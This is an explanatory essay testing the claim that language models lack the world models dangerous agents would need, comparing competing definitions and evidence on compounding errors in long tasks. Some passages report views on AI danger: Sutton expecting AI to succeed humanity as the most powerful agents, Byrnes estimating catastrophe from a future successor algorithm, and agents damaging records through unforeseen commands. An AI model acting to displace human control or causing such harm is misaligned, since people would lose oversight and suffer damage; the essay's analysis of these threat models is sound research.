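# Do Language Models Lack the World Models That Dangerous Agents Would Need?

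## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on text. Some researchers and company heads fear that systems built on these models could one day act against human interests and do serious harm. Some sceptics reply that a network that has only learned to continue text has no world model. A world model, in the broad sense, is anything inside a system that lets it predict how its environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Without one, the sceptics argue, a system cannot foresee the results of its actions or steer towards an aim when circumstances change. Some of them conclude that such systems cannot be the danger that others describe.

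That reasoning has several steps, and people who accept one often reject another.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers first train the network to predict text. They split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feed the network passages. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. When it writes, it produces one token, adds it to the passage and predicts again from the longer passage. This process is called autoregressive generation.

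A pure text predictor may well follow a question with more questions, so developers train it further. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, and the algorithm makes the kind they prefer more likely. In another, reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly attempts a task, such as a programming problem with automatic tests, and the algorithm strengthens the choices that led to reward. Reinforcement learning matters to the argument because the results of the model's own choices shape its weights, whereas a model predicting recorded text learns passively from what other people did. Many models also learn from images.

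A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The loop allows the model to predict what a command will do before issuing it, but doesn't require it to. The training text contains many records of commands followed by their results, and a network that predicts such text well has to predict the results too.

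### The four premises

Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises. The wording is a reconstruction, since sceptics seldom state every step.

1. Text-trained autoregressive models lack a grounded predictive model of the world.
2. Robust goal pursuit needs such a model.
3. A system is dangerous only if it can pursue goals robustly.
4. Additions such as images, reinforcement learning and tools will not close the gap.

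"Grounded" means that the system's symbols connect to what they refer to, through perception, action or some other causal link. "Robust" means that the pursuit continues despite changed conditions and obstacles. Premises 1 to 3 together imply that a model trained on text alone is not dangerous. Few people worry about such a model, because the agents that companies sell have gone through reinforcement learning and use tools. The argument depends on premise 4 to extend the conclusion to those agents.

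### LeCun, Sutton and Marcus

Yann LeCun has come closest to holding all four. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind computer vision. He is a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in a lecture on 1 April 2026 he called today's systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and said that almost none of today's popular agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

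LeCun's slides for the lecture, *World Models* (2026), contrast two kinds of agent. A reactive agent uses a learned rule π to map the current state *s* straight to an action, *a* = π(*s*), and has "no way to imagine the effect of actions". LeCun puts agents based on language models in this group. A planning agent turns its observations into a representation of the current state, proposes a sequence of actions, and uses a world model *f* to predict the state that each action would lead to, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*). A task cost measures how far the predicted outcome falls short of the goal, and guardrail costs penalise predicted states that break a safety rule. The agent then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. LeCun's example is a trip from his office to Paris, where a coarse plan (get to the airport) sets subgoals for a finer one (go down to the street, find a taxi).

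The contrast supports premise 2 better than premise 1, because it sorts agents by their design, and we can't tell from a network's design what it has learned. A network that outputs only actions might still compute their likely consequences internally, and finding out takes experiments on trained networks. Language models also reason in writing before they act, and some of that writing consists of predictions. LeCun is aware of this but unimpressed. In conversation with the investor Annelies Gamble, whose firm has backed AMI Labs, he described written reasoning as an inefficient way of forcing a text predictor to approximate search. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* also reports that he makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning more or less consists of manipulating symbols. These exceptions are large, because language-model agents do much of their work in software.

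On premise 4, LeCun argues that generative prediction works for text but fails on video and sensor data, which are continuous, noisy and full of unpredictable detail. In his slides, he advises researchers to plan with a world model and to use reinforcement learning only to correct that model when a plan goes wrong. He told the New York Times in January 2026 that the industry's present course leads to what the heading of NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) calls a "dead end". He has a commercial stake in being right, since his company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion by the time of the Brown lecture.

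Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, states premise 1 flatly. In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but cannot predict what will happen. He argued that the next token is an action, because it is what the model should say, and that the model has no expectation of how the world will respond. Patel objected that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to reply and get a prediction. Sutton answered that the model would respond to the question but would not be surprised if something else happened, and would not change as a result.

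Sutton's picture of an agent has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a transition model, meaning a belief about what will follow from each action. This is close to premise 2. He sounds firm on premise 4, but his support for it is a generalisation from the history of AI research, not a proof that learning from experience cannot start from a language model. When Patel asked why it could not, Sutton conceded that "there's never any reason why that has to be bad", but said that in practice it had always turned out badly, because researchers who build on human knowledge get locked into it. He added that he was speculating about the cause. He too has since founded a company based on his view, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In a later interview, Sequoia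 Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is a milder view than his words to Patel suggest.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, also thinks language models lack world models, but he defines the term differently. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, published in June 2025, he described world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of some part of the world. His example is a foraging ant, which keeps track of its position as it wanders and can therefore walk straight home. Marcus's definition emphasizes tracking the current state of the world, while LeCun's emphasizes predicting what an action would change. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus wrote that the problems he had described,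 including those with chess, remained.

Marcus accepts premise 4 only in part. He thinks more data and training will not help, but adding the right kind of component could. In a footnote to the June essay, he points out that Stockfish, the leading chess program, combines a neural network that evaluates moves with a symbolic procedure that searches through them. He regards such hybrids as the way forward.

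### Too weak, or unreliable and therefore hazardous

Sceptics who agree about the missing world model draw two different conclusions about danger, and LeCun has drawn both.

The reassuring argument is older. In June 2023 Yann LeCun called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In October 2024 a Wall Street Journal interviewer asked him whether people should fear that AIs would soon grow powerful enough to be a hazard, and he replied, "that's complete B.S." Mind Matters included the word "soon" when it quoted the passage, but TechSpot left it out and reported that he dismissed the idea that AI will ever become smart enough to threaten humanity. That is not his view, since he wrote on a 2026 slide that machines will eventually surpass humans. He was reassuring because he considered present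 systems weak. According to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he argued that a house cat has a mental model of its physical surroundings, remembers, reasons a little and can plan, while current AI does none of this.

At Brown in 2026, he drew a different conclusion from the same deficiency. He said that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences is a very bad method and "might be dangerous". Both statements can be true because they concern different harms. A system too weak to outwit humanity can still wreck a company's records, or do something worse, if somebody gives it access and it does not foresee what a command will do.

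Marcus has long leaned towards this second conclusion. The news agency AFP, in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), described him as believing that the technology is too flawed to be transformative, but he still worries about its use. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that he would not want to entrust "global infrastructure or the future of humanity" to such a system, and his June 2025 essay described military use of these tools as "halfway between alarming and preposterous". On this view, the danger grows as people trust the system more, and would shrink if the system became more competent.

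### Dangerous AI by another route

Little follows from either conclusion about what comes after language models. Sutton expects AI systems, or humans augmented by them, to succeed humanity as the most powerful agents on Earth. He calls this inevitable and encourages people to think of it positively. He therefore accepts premise 1 but rejects any reassurance others might take from it.

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the same sort of transition and dreads it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) writes that language models will not scale to superintelligence with multimodal data, reinforcement learning, scaffolding (the software around a model) or anything else, "not soon, not ever". This is premise 4 almost word for word. He instead expects someone to discover a learning algorithm closer to the one in the human brain, "probably" within 5 to 25 years.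 It would need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming processor for training. Once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take another 0 to 30 person-years of work. He offers these numbers as guesses. His main evidence that such an algorithm is possible is the existence of the brain.

Byrnes, however, bases his case on a claim other than premise 1. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), from the podcast Doom Debates, he says that language models get their power from imitating people, and that they cannot keep building new concepts on earlier new ones because new knowledge stays in the text they are reading and never enters the weights. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. He thinks they would not invent all of science from scratch,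 as humans did. A model could fail that test and still accurately predict what a command will do to a computer.

He puts the probability of catastrophe at 90 per cent, nearly all of it from the successor technology. He doubts that language models could wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves, but he is not certain, and he encourages others to work on their safety. He worries most about the people trying to replace language models, who in his view often present their work as a contribution to safety. LeCun's slides describe AMI Labs's planned systems as "controllable and safe". Both men think language models are the wrong design, but they disagree about whether developing a better one would be good.

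### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 fails if a text-trained model internally tracks the state of its environment and uses that to predict the results of actions that its training text does not describe. Correct behaviour alone is weak evidence that a model does this. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York City without having formed an accurate map of it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell finds that published definitions agree that a world model captures something causal and abstract, beyond a large set of statistical associations. Sutton's standard is stricter because he requires the system to change when a prediction fails. Patel replied that models do notice and correct their mistakes while working on a problem.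 Their weights stay fixed as they do so, however, and a network with fixed weights would fail a strict version of Sutton's test no matter how accurately it predicted, so the test measures continual learning at least as much as prediction.

A defender of the premise could also appeal to the word "grounded". Even if a model were shown to predict well, they could deny that its symbols connect to the world in the right way. The premise would then survive as worded, but the argument would fail unless they also explained why pursuing goals requires that connection as well as good predictions.

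A system that keeps pursuing a goal through unfamiliar obstacles without making any internal predictions would be a counterexample to premise 2. The robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks thought this was the better way to build machines. By the late 1980s he had abandoned explicit models, remarking that "the world is its own best model" (quoted in Quanta Magazine). A robot that senses its surroundings often enough can react to what is there. An agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else is doing much the same. So an agent that completes long tasks under changed conditions counts against the argument as a whole, but does not show which part is wrong. The agent may have learned a world model from text training or reinforcement learning, or it may be working without one.

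On a plain reading, Premise 3 is false if even one system that pursues goals poorly can do serious harm, whether by accident or in the hands of a malicious user. In his warning at Brown, LeCun already assumes that such a system can. The premise is far more plausible if "dangerous" refers only to a system that pursues a harmful aim of its own against resistance, but it then offers no assurance about accidents or misuse.

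Testing premise 4 requires comparing the same model before and after an addition. If training on images or by reinforcement learning lets a model predict consequences it could not predict before, and the gain carries over to situations outside that training, the premise is false for that addition. Tools are harder to judge because the predicting may happen in a simulator or search program outside the network. This matters because an opponent faces the whole system. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, wins by combining a neural network that evaluates positions with a search procedure that looks ahead.

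## What counts as a world model?

Researchers use "world model" in at least seven senses, and a system can have a world model in one sense but not in another. A robot that delivers parcels in a four-room building can illustrate the differences. The rooms form a square, with the post room in the north-west, the office in the north-east, the kitchen in the south-west and the lab in the south-east. Doors connect the post room to the office and the kitchen, and the office to the lab. A solid wall separates the kitchen from the lab. The robot can try to move north, south, east or west, and it stays where it is if there is no door in that direction.

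Suppose that engineers build four systems for this robot.

- The **room reader** is a neural network that spots obstacles in camera images. Nobody trained it to recognise rooms, but its internal activity reveals which room the robot is in.
- The **move table** lists where each move leads from each room, sixteen entries in all.
- The **footage generator** continues a clip from the robot's camera so convincingly that viewers take it for a real recording. It does not receive the robot's moves as input.
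- The **arriving policy** chooses moves and always gets the robot to the lab. Nobody has looked inside it.

The move table looks like this:

| From | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post room | stays | office | kitchen | stays |
| Office | stays | stays | lab | post room |
| Kitchen | post room | stays | stays | stays |
| Lab | office | stays | stays | stays |

### Models for trying out actions

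In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed an early version of the idea. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions in its head, he argued, can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. By a model he meant a working mechanism whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the real process do, even if it looks nothing like that process. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to give the water level at any moment. Craik did not restrict such models to brains, and he treated words and numbers as symbols that can model real processes, so his definition does not rule out a system that operates on text. It implies testing whether the system can run through an action's results before taking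 the action.

In reinforcement learning, the transition function P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each next state *s*′ when an agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The move table is a transition function in which every probability is 0 or 1. If the door leading south from the office to the lab jammed one time in ten, P(lab | office, south) would be 0.9 and P(office | office, south) would be 0.1. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often use "world model" to mean only a learned transition function with a predictor of reward. To test for one, you vary the action and compare the predicted next state with the real one. How the system stores its states and what they are made of don't matter.

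A real robot has to work out its state from a camera image. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*, which made the term popular in deep learning, deals with this problem. *Physical AI* (2026) divides their design into visual compression, temporal memory and a controller. The first network compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The memory network uses that list and the chosen action to predict the next list. The controller picks actions using the compressed image and the memory. Ha and Schmidhuber showed that a controller can learn entirely inside the memory network's predictions. This suggests testing a world model by checking whether a controller trained inside it also succeeds in the real environment. In the four-room building, the room reader roughly corresponds to the compressor, the move table to the memory network and the arriving policy to the controller.

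### Looking for the state inside a network

Other researchers drop the requirement about actions and ask what a trained network represents. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, base their definition on probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of the world from a network's internal activity. Let *w* be the actual situation, α the process that turns it into input (here, the camera), *f*₁ the part of the network that produces the internal activity, and *g* the probe. Let φ be the description that interests the researcher, here the name of the current room. The network contains a world model if, to a good approximation,

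*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

where *g* and φ both come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Without that restriction, a complicated probe could work out the room by itself and the network would get the credit.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function could read the state straight from the input. If the four rooms were painted four different colours, the pixels would be enough to identify the room, and finding it inside the network would show very little. The model must also be *emergent*, meaning that the state isn't readable from the output either. If a network were trained to name rooms, finding the room inside it would be unsurprising. Finally, the model must be *causal*, meaning that the internal state affects what the network does. Li and colleagues cite a network that learned to predict Amazon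 reviews one character at a time and had a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. Researchers could make the network write negative or positive reviews by fixing that neuron at different values.

Correct answers alone do not satisfy this definition. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves so far, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game. A similar lookup table for the four-room building would need 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) entries to cover every list of ten moves. The move table needs only sixteen because it depends only on the current room and the next move.

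Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that an ordinary probe can establish whether a network has a world model. A probe may be able to read several different descriptions of the state from the same internal activity, without showing which one the network uses. Interventions like the one on the mood neuron help, but only for the behaviour the researcher examines. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states and a mapping φ that assigns each input *x* to one of them, so that the correct output, *y* = *g*(φ(*x*)), depends only on the state. For example, if the inputs are lists of moves starting from the post room, "east, south" and "south, north, east, south" both end in the lab, so a network that has learned the right mapping should treat them alike, whatever the task.

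Their test looks at how a network learns new tasks. Applied to the building, it would go as follows. The experimenter assigns each room a 0 or a 1 at random, shows the network a few labelled inputs and records its guesses for the rest, then repeats this with many fresh assignments. Two scores summarise the guesses:

- respecting state: how often two inputs from the same room receive the same label;
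- distinguishing state: how often two inputs from different rooms receive different labels.

A network that always answers 1 gets a perfect score for respecting state and zero for distinguishing it. An ideal learner would also get a perfect score on the first measure, but about one half on the second, because two random labels agree half the time.

Neither of these definitions mentions the effects of actions, but some inputs require a network to track them. A network can recognise a kitchen in a photograph without any information about where the doors lead. To work out which room someone is in from a list of their moves, it has to get the effect of each move right, whether by one general rule or many local ones. Planning also requires comparing moves that nobody has made, not just following moves that someone has already chosen.

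### Convincing footage and LeCun's exclusions

Companies that build video generators often call them world models too. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, reports that NVIDIA defines a world model as a system that learns how an environment behaves from several kinds of data and generates videos that capture its spatial and physical properties. Under this definition, one tests a world model by checking whether its videos look and behave like the real environment.

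Footage can pass that check and still be of little use to a planner. Suppose that in the recordings the robot leaves the post room by the east door 70 per cent of the time and by the south door 30 per cent. The footage generator will then show the office in about 70 per cent of its continuations, whichever door the robot is considering. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains that a predictor without access to the action averages over the behaviour in its data. With *h* for the history so far and *o*′ for the next observation,

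P(*o*′ | *h*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *h*) P(*o*′ | *h*, *a*).

The planner needs the last factor for an action it chooses, but the generator supplies only the sum. Some researchers therefore reserve the term "world model" for video generators that take actions as input. *WorldFoundry* (2026) similarly requires a system to infer a lasting state from its observations, predict coherent changes in that state and produce different futures for different actions.

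LeCun's slides define a world model more strictly, as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation. He says world models should not be world simulators, digital twins (detailed software replicas of real objects), generative models or video generators. He excludes these because a generator must produce unpredictable detail that a planner can ignore. The robot, for example, needs only "in the lab, parcel on board" and can ignore the reflections on the lab floor. LeCun's own design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore learns to predict representations instead of pixels. His exclusions also cover Ha and Schmidhuber's image compressor, because it was a variational autoencoder, which the slides count as a generative architecture.

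The four systems fare as follows:

| Definition | Room reader | Move table | Footage generator | Arriving policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craik: small-scale model for trying out actions | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Transition function P(*s*′ \| *s*, *a*) | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Ha and Schmidhuber: compression plus prediction from actions | Compression only | Prediction only | No | Unknown |
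| Li and colleagues: state readable by a probe | Yes, if the further conditions hold | No, the room is its input | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vafa and colleagues: state mapping behind all correct answers | Unknown | For its own task, but it cannot learn others | Unknown | Unknown |
| Generator of plausible video | No | No | Yes | No |
| LeCun: action-conditioned predictor in an abstract space | No | Only with an encoder for camera images | No | Unknown |

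The move table fits LeCun's definition better than the photorealistic generator does. It lacks only a way to identify rooms from camera images, which the room reader could supply. Together, the table and the room reader would make a small but usable world model.

The arriving policy is mostly "unknown" because a robot can reach the lab in very different ways. It might consult the move table, or it might keep the wall on its right until the camera picks up a sign in the lab, which in this building takes it through every room if necessary. A wall-follower doesn't know which room it is in until it arrives. It may also be useless for other errands, since knowing only whether it is in the lab doesn't help it find the kitchen. *Physical AI* notes that a state good enough for ranking one policy's actions may not be enough for a different objective.

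### Is a language model a world model by definition?

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, June 2026), an opinion paper, argues that every autoregressive language model is already a world model of a restricted kind. Dubois takes the usual formal components (a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* and a distribution over starting states) and applies them to text. The states are all finite sequences of tokens from the model's vocabulary *V*, written *V*\*. The only possible action is to choose the next token, so *A* = *V*. The transition function always appends the chosen token to the sequence, so *T*(*s*, *a*) = *s*·*a*. The trained network is the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token.

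The construction is formally correct, but its transition function carries no information about anything outside the text. Suppose the east door of a post room leads to the office, and a model reads "The robot leaves the post room by the east door and enters the" and adds "kitchen". The model is wrong about the building, but the next state is still the old text plus the word "kitchen", exactly as *T* predicts. A program that picked its tokens at random would have the same states, actions and transition function, so it would also qualify. Dubois concedes the main point when he calls the transition trivial and writes that "all content is in the policy". *OpenWorldLib* (2026) warns more generally that many tasks formally satisfy the standard equations without serving the core purpose of a world model.

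We therefore have to ask what the policy has learned. Zhu formalizes what a network can learn from records of actions and their results. When the network predicts the tokens of an action, it acts as a policy, estimating P(*a* | *h*). When it predicts the tokens of the observation that follows, it estimates P(*o*′ | *h*, *a*), as a world model does in reinforcement learning. The same training objective teaches both. In the sentence about the east door, the missing word reports an observation, and a model that knows the building will give "office" a high probability. Whether real models do this accurately is an empirical question. Zhu cautions that a model can produce plausible sequences without having learned accurate dynamics, especially for unfamiliar interventions and over long periods.

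Dubois's stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the formal construction, is that LeCun confuses a model's interface with its representation. His main evidence is a network that learned a board game from lists of moves and tracks the position internally. Dubois also describes intermediate designs, such as networks that predict several tokens at once or their own next internal state, and places JEPA at the far end of this range. If he is right, researchers could move gradually from language models to LeCun's kind of world model, but that wouldn't establish how much a present-day model can predict.

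### The strength that the argument needs

From weakest to strongest, the definitions run roughly as follows:

1. a formal world model over token sequences, which any text generator has;
2. a generator of convincing observations;
3. an internal state that a probe can read;
4. a state mapping that governs the system's answers across tasks;
5. accurate predictions of what each available action would do, starting from the current state (Craik and reinforcement learning, with Ha and Schmidhuber adding that the system learns its own states from raw observations);
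6. LeCun's causal predictor, which must also work in an abstract space and must not be generative;
7. a model of the physical world through every sense. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) comes close to this, since it limits the term to the physical world and requires a model to handle all perceptual modalities.

The order is not strict. The move table gives the correct result for every action but does not include the current room, which someone has to supply. Li and colleagues remark that a network like Ha and Schmidhuber's need not contain a world model in Li's sense.

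Premise 2, that robust goal pursuit needs a world model, is most plausible at level 5. An agent that has to reach its goal despite obstacles would benefit greatly from knowing its situation and the likely results of its options. A wall-follower can do without this knowledge, and whether an agent strictly needs it depends partly on theorems about agents and transition functions. Levels 6 and 7 include more than robust goal pursuit requires. Stockfish needs only the exact rules of chess to look ahead, and it has no model of the physical world. An agent that administers computers has to know what its commands will do to the files, but it can manage without a sense of touch.

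Premise 1, that text-trained models lack a world model, is easiest to defend under the definitions at the top of the list. A network trained only on text has no model that covers all the senses, and LeCun's slides classify language models as generative architectures, so they don't meet his definition regardless of what they have learned. The premise is false at level 1. At the levels in between, whether it is true depends on experimental results.

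The two premises support the conclusion only if the kind of world model that language models lack (premise 1) is a kind that dangerous agents need (premise 2). A sceptic who shows that language models lack a physical model of the world, and infers that they cannot pursue goals in software, is using "world model" in two senses. Defenders of language models can make the opposite mistake. Finding the current state in a network with a probe (level 3) does not show that the network can predict the results of its actions (level 5), a subject that Li and colleagues explicitly leave to future work. They also report witnessing "heated conversations where it's not clear what people are actually arguing about".

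Premise 1 must also specify an environment and a degree of accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will at best contain *local* world models, which work for some kinds of input but not others, and they expect many networks to mix such models with rules of thumb. A model could be good at predicting the effects of shell commands but bad at predicting what happens when someone pushes a glass off a table. To support the argument, the premise must claim that text-trained models cannot predict the results of their available actions accurately enough to choose among them effectively, in the environments where people fear the models might do harm.

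## Do errors in generated text compound until long tasks fail?

LeCun has a short mathematical argument that language models must fail at long tasks, whatever they have learned about the world. He put it on a slide for a debate at New York University in March 2023, under the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A language model cannot take back a token once it has written it. Suppose that each token has a chance *e* of spoiling the output. The output is still right after one token with probability 1 − *e*, after two with probability (1 − *e*)², and after *n* tokens with probability

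P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.01, the probability falls just below one half after 69 tokens, or about 50 words of English. After 1,000 tokens it is roughly 1 in 23,000. Agents write many thousands of tokens during a task, so if the argument is sound, they cannot pursue a goal for long.

The algebra is correct, but it rests on four assumptions:

- errors are independent of one another;
- the error rate stays constant;
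- the model never recovers from an error;
- there is only one correct path, so any departure from it counts as an error.

None of these assumptions holds in general, though some of the ways they fail make matters worse for language models. The formula is also not specific to text and applies equally to a clerk copying figures. People finish long tasks by making few errors and correcting many of them.

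### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

Rearranging the formula gives it a more hopeful look. Let *p* be the chance of getting a step right, and ask how many steps *H* a model can take before its chance of a perfect record drops to *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms gives

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, under assumptions they describe as similar to LeCun's. For an even chance of success (*s* = 0.5), a model with *p* = 0.99 can take 69 steps and a model with *p* = 0.999 can take 693. The improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the feasible task ten times longer, though it looks negligible on a test of single steps. A further tenfold cut in errors would allow about 6,900 steps. Steady cuts in the error rate could therefore produce exponential growth in task length, like the growth that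 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, has measured in software work.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon just as sharply. If a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of 693 steps. For a 99 per cent chance, the task can be only about ten steps long.

So the formula sets no fixed limit on task length. The dispute is about how large *e* is and what happens after an error.

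### Error rates within a single task

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant by giving models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total.

All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Qwen3-32B did best of the models answering without written reasoning, but its chance of having made no errors fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1 per cent, that would not have happened until turn 69. LeCun's formula, with the error rate taken from the first turn, would have overestimated the chance of an error-free run here.

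The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the input explains part of the drop. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. They call this effect self-conditioning, because a network trained to continue text tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, flawless record almost perfectly, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate.

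Written reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns helped. Asking models to check their previous totals worked less well, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

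Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions that a model could do in one answer. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 2,176 and 432 numbers respectively and still get the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error in every 9,750 additions. The task is artificial, but these results refute the idea that generating one token at a time limits a model to short chains of dependent steps.

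The assumption that errors are independent also fits the evidence poorly. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) used about 200,000 prompts to test three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including adding long numbers, reversing lists and moving the disks of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. They report that a formula of LeCun's type "does not fit the empirical data well". In their account, small inaccuracies in the network's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant earlier tokens, build up as the task gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold.

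Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r c*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. Suppose that this curve and LeCun's both pass through one half at length 69. At length 7, LeCun's formula gives 93 per cent and the new one practically 100. At length 690, LeCun's gives 0.1 per cent and the new one 0.7. Accuracy thus stays high for a while, drops, and then declines more slowly than an exponential. Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula matched most of the tasks well but failed completely in one case, and they reached it by plausible assumptions instead of a proof. It still predicts failure on sufficiently long tasks.

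### A million steps without an error

If a model's own record misleads it, hiding the record can help. Sinha and colleagues found that the models they tested lasted longer when shown only the most recent turns. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this idea to its extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Language models working alone had usually managed five or six disks before failing. Twenty disks need 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

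Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call contained only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. It repeated the call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, then went on to the next move. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

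The effect of voting follows from a short calculation. If an answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), then a lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

About one in 1,000 short answers in this experiment was wrong. Without voting, the chance of completing a million moves without an error would be practically zero. With *k* = 3, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1 per cent. Errors still compound as LeCun's formula implies, but voting makes *e* a million times smaller with a few extra calls per move. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

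Voting can do this only if separate answers don't share mistakes. In two trial runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong in both. During the full run, a few moves took many rounds of voting, including one that took 18. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped in the running-sum task, probably because their votes all came from a model reading the same long record, so whatever misled one answer misled the others too.

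Although the experiment ran for a million steps, it is limited evidence about how well models pursue goals. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves. They gave the model a complete description of the situation on every call, and a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle. An agent in an office or on a network has to work out its own steps from partial information, and sometimes most of its votes on a step will be wrong.

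### Error rates across many different tasks

METR's measurements cover more realistic work. METR records how long tasks take skilled humans and how often agents complete them. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that the risk of failing in the next minute is the same however far the agent has got. This is LeCun's formula with time in place of tokens. Success then has a half-life equal to the 50 per cent horizon *T*, so the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2 to the power −*t*/*T*.

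Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival times, which adds a shape parameter *k*:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)ᵏ).

A value of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. Below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton's estimates were significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37. The following success rates result from putting those values into the formula:

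| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
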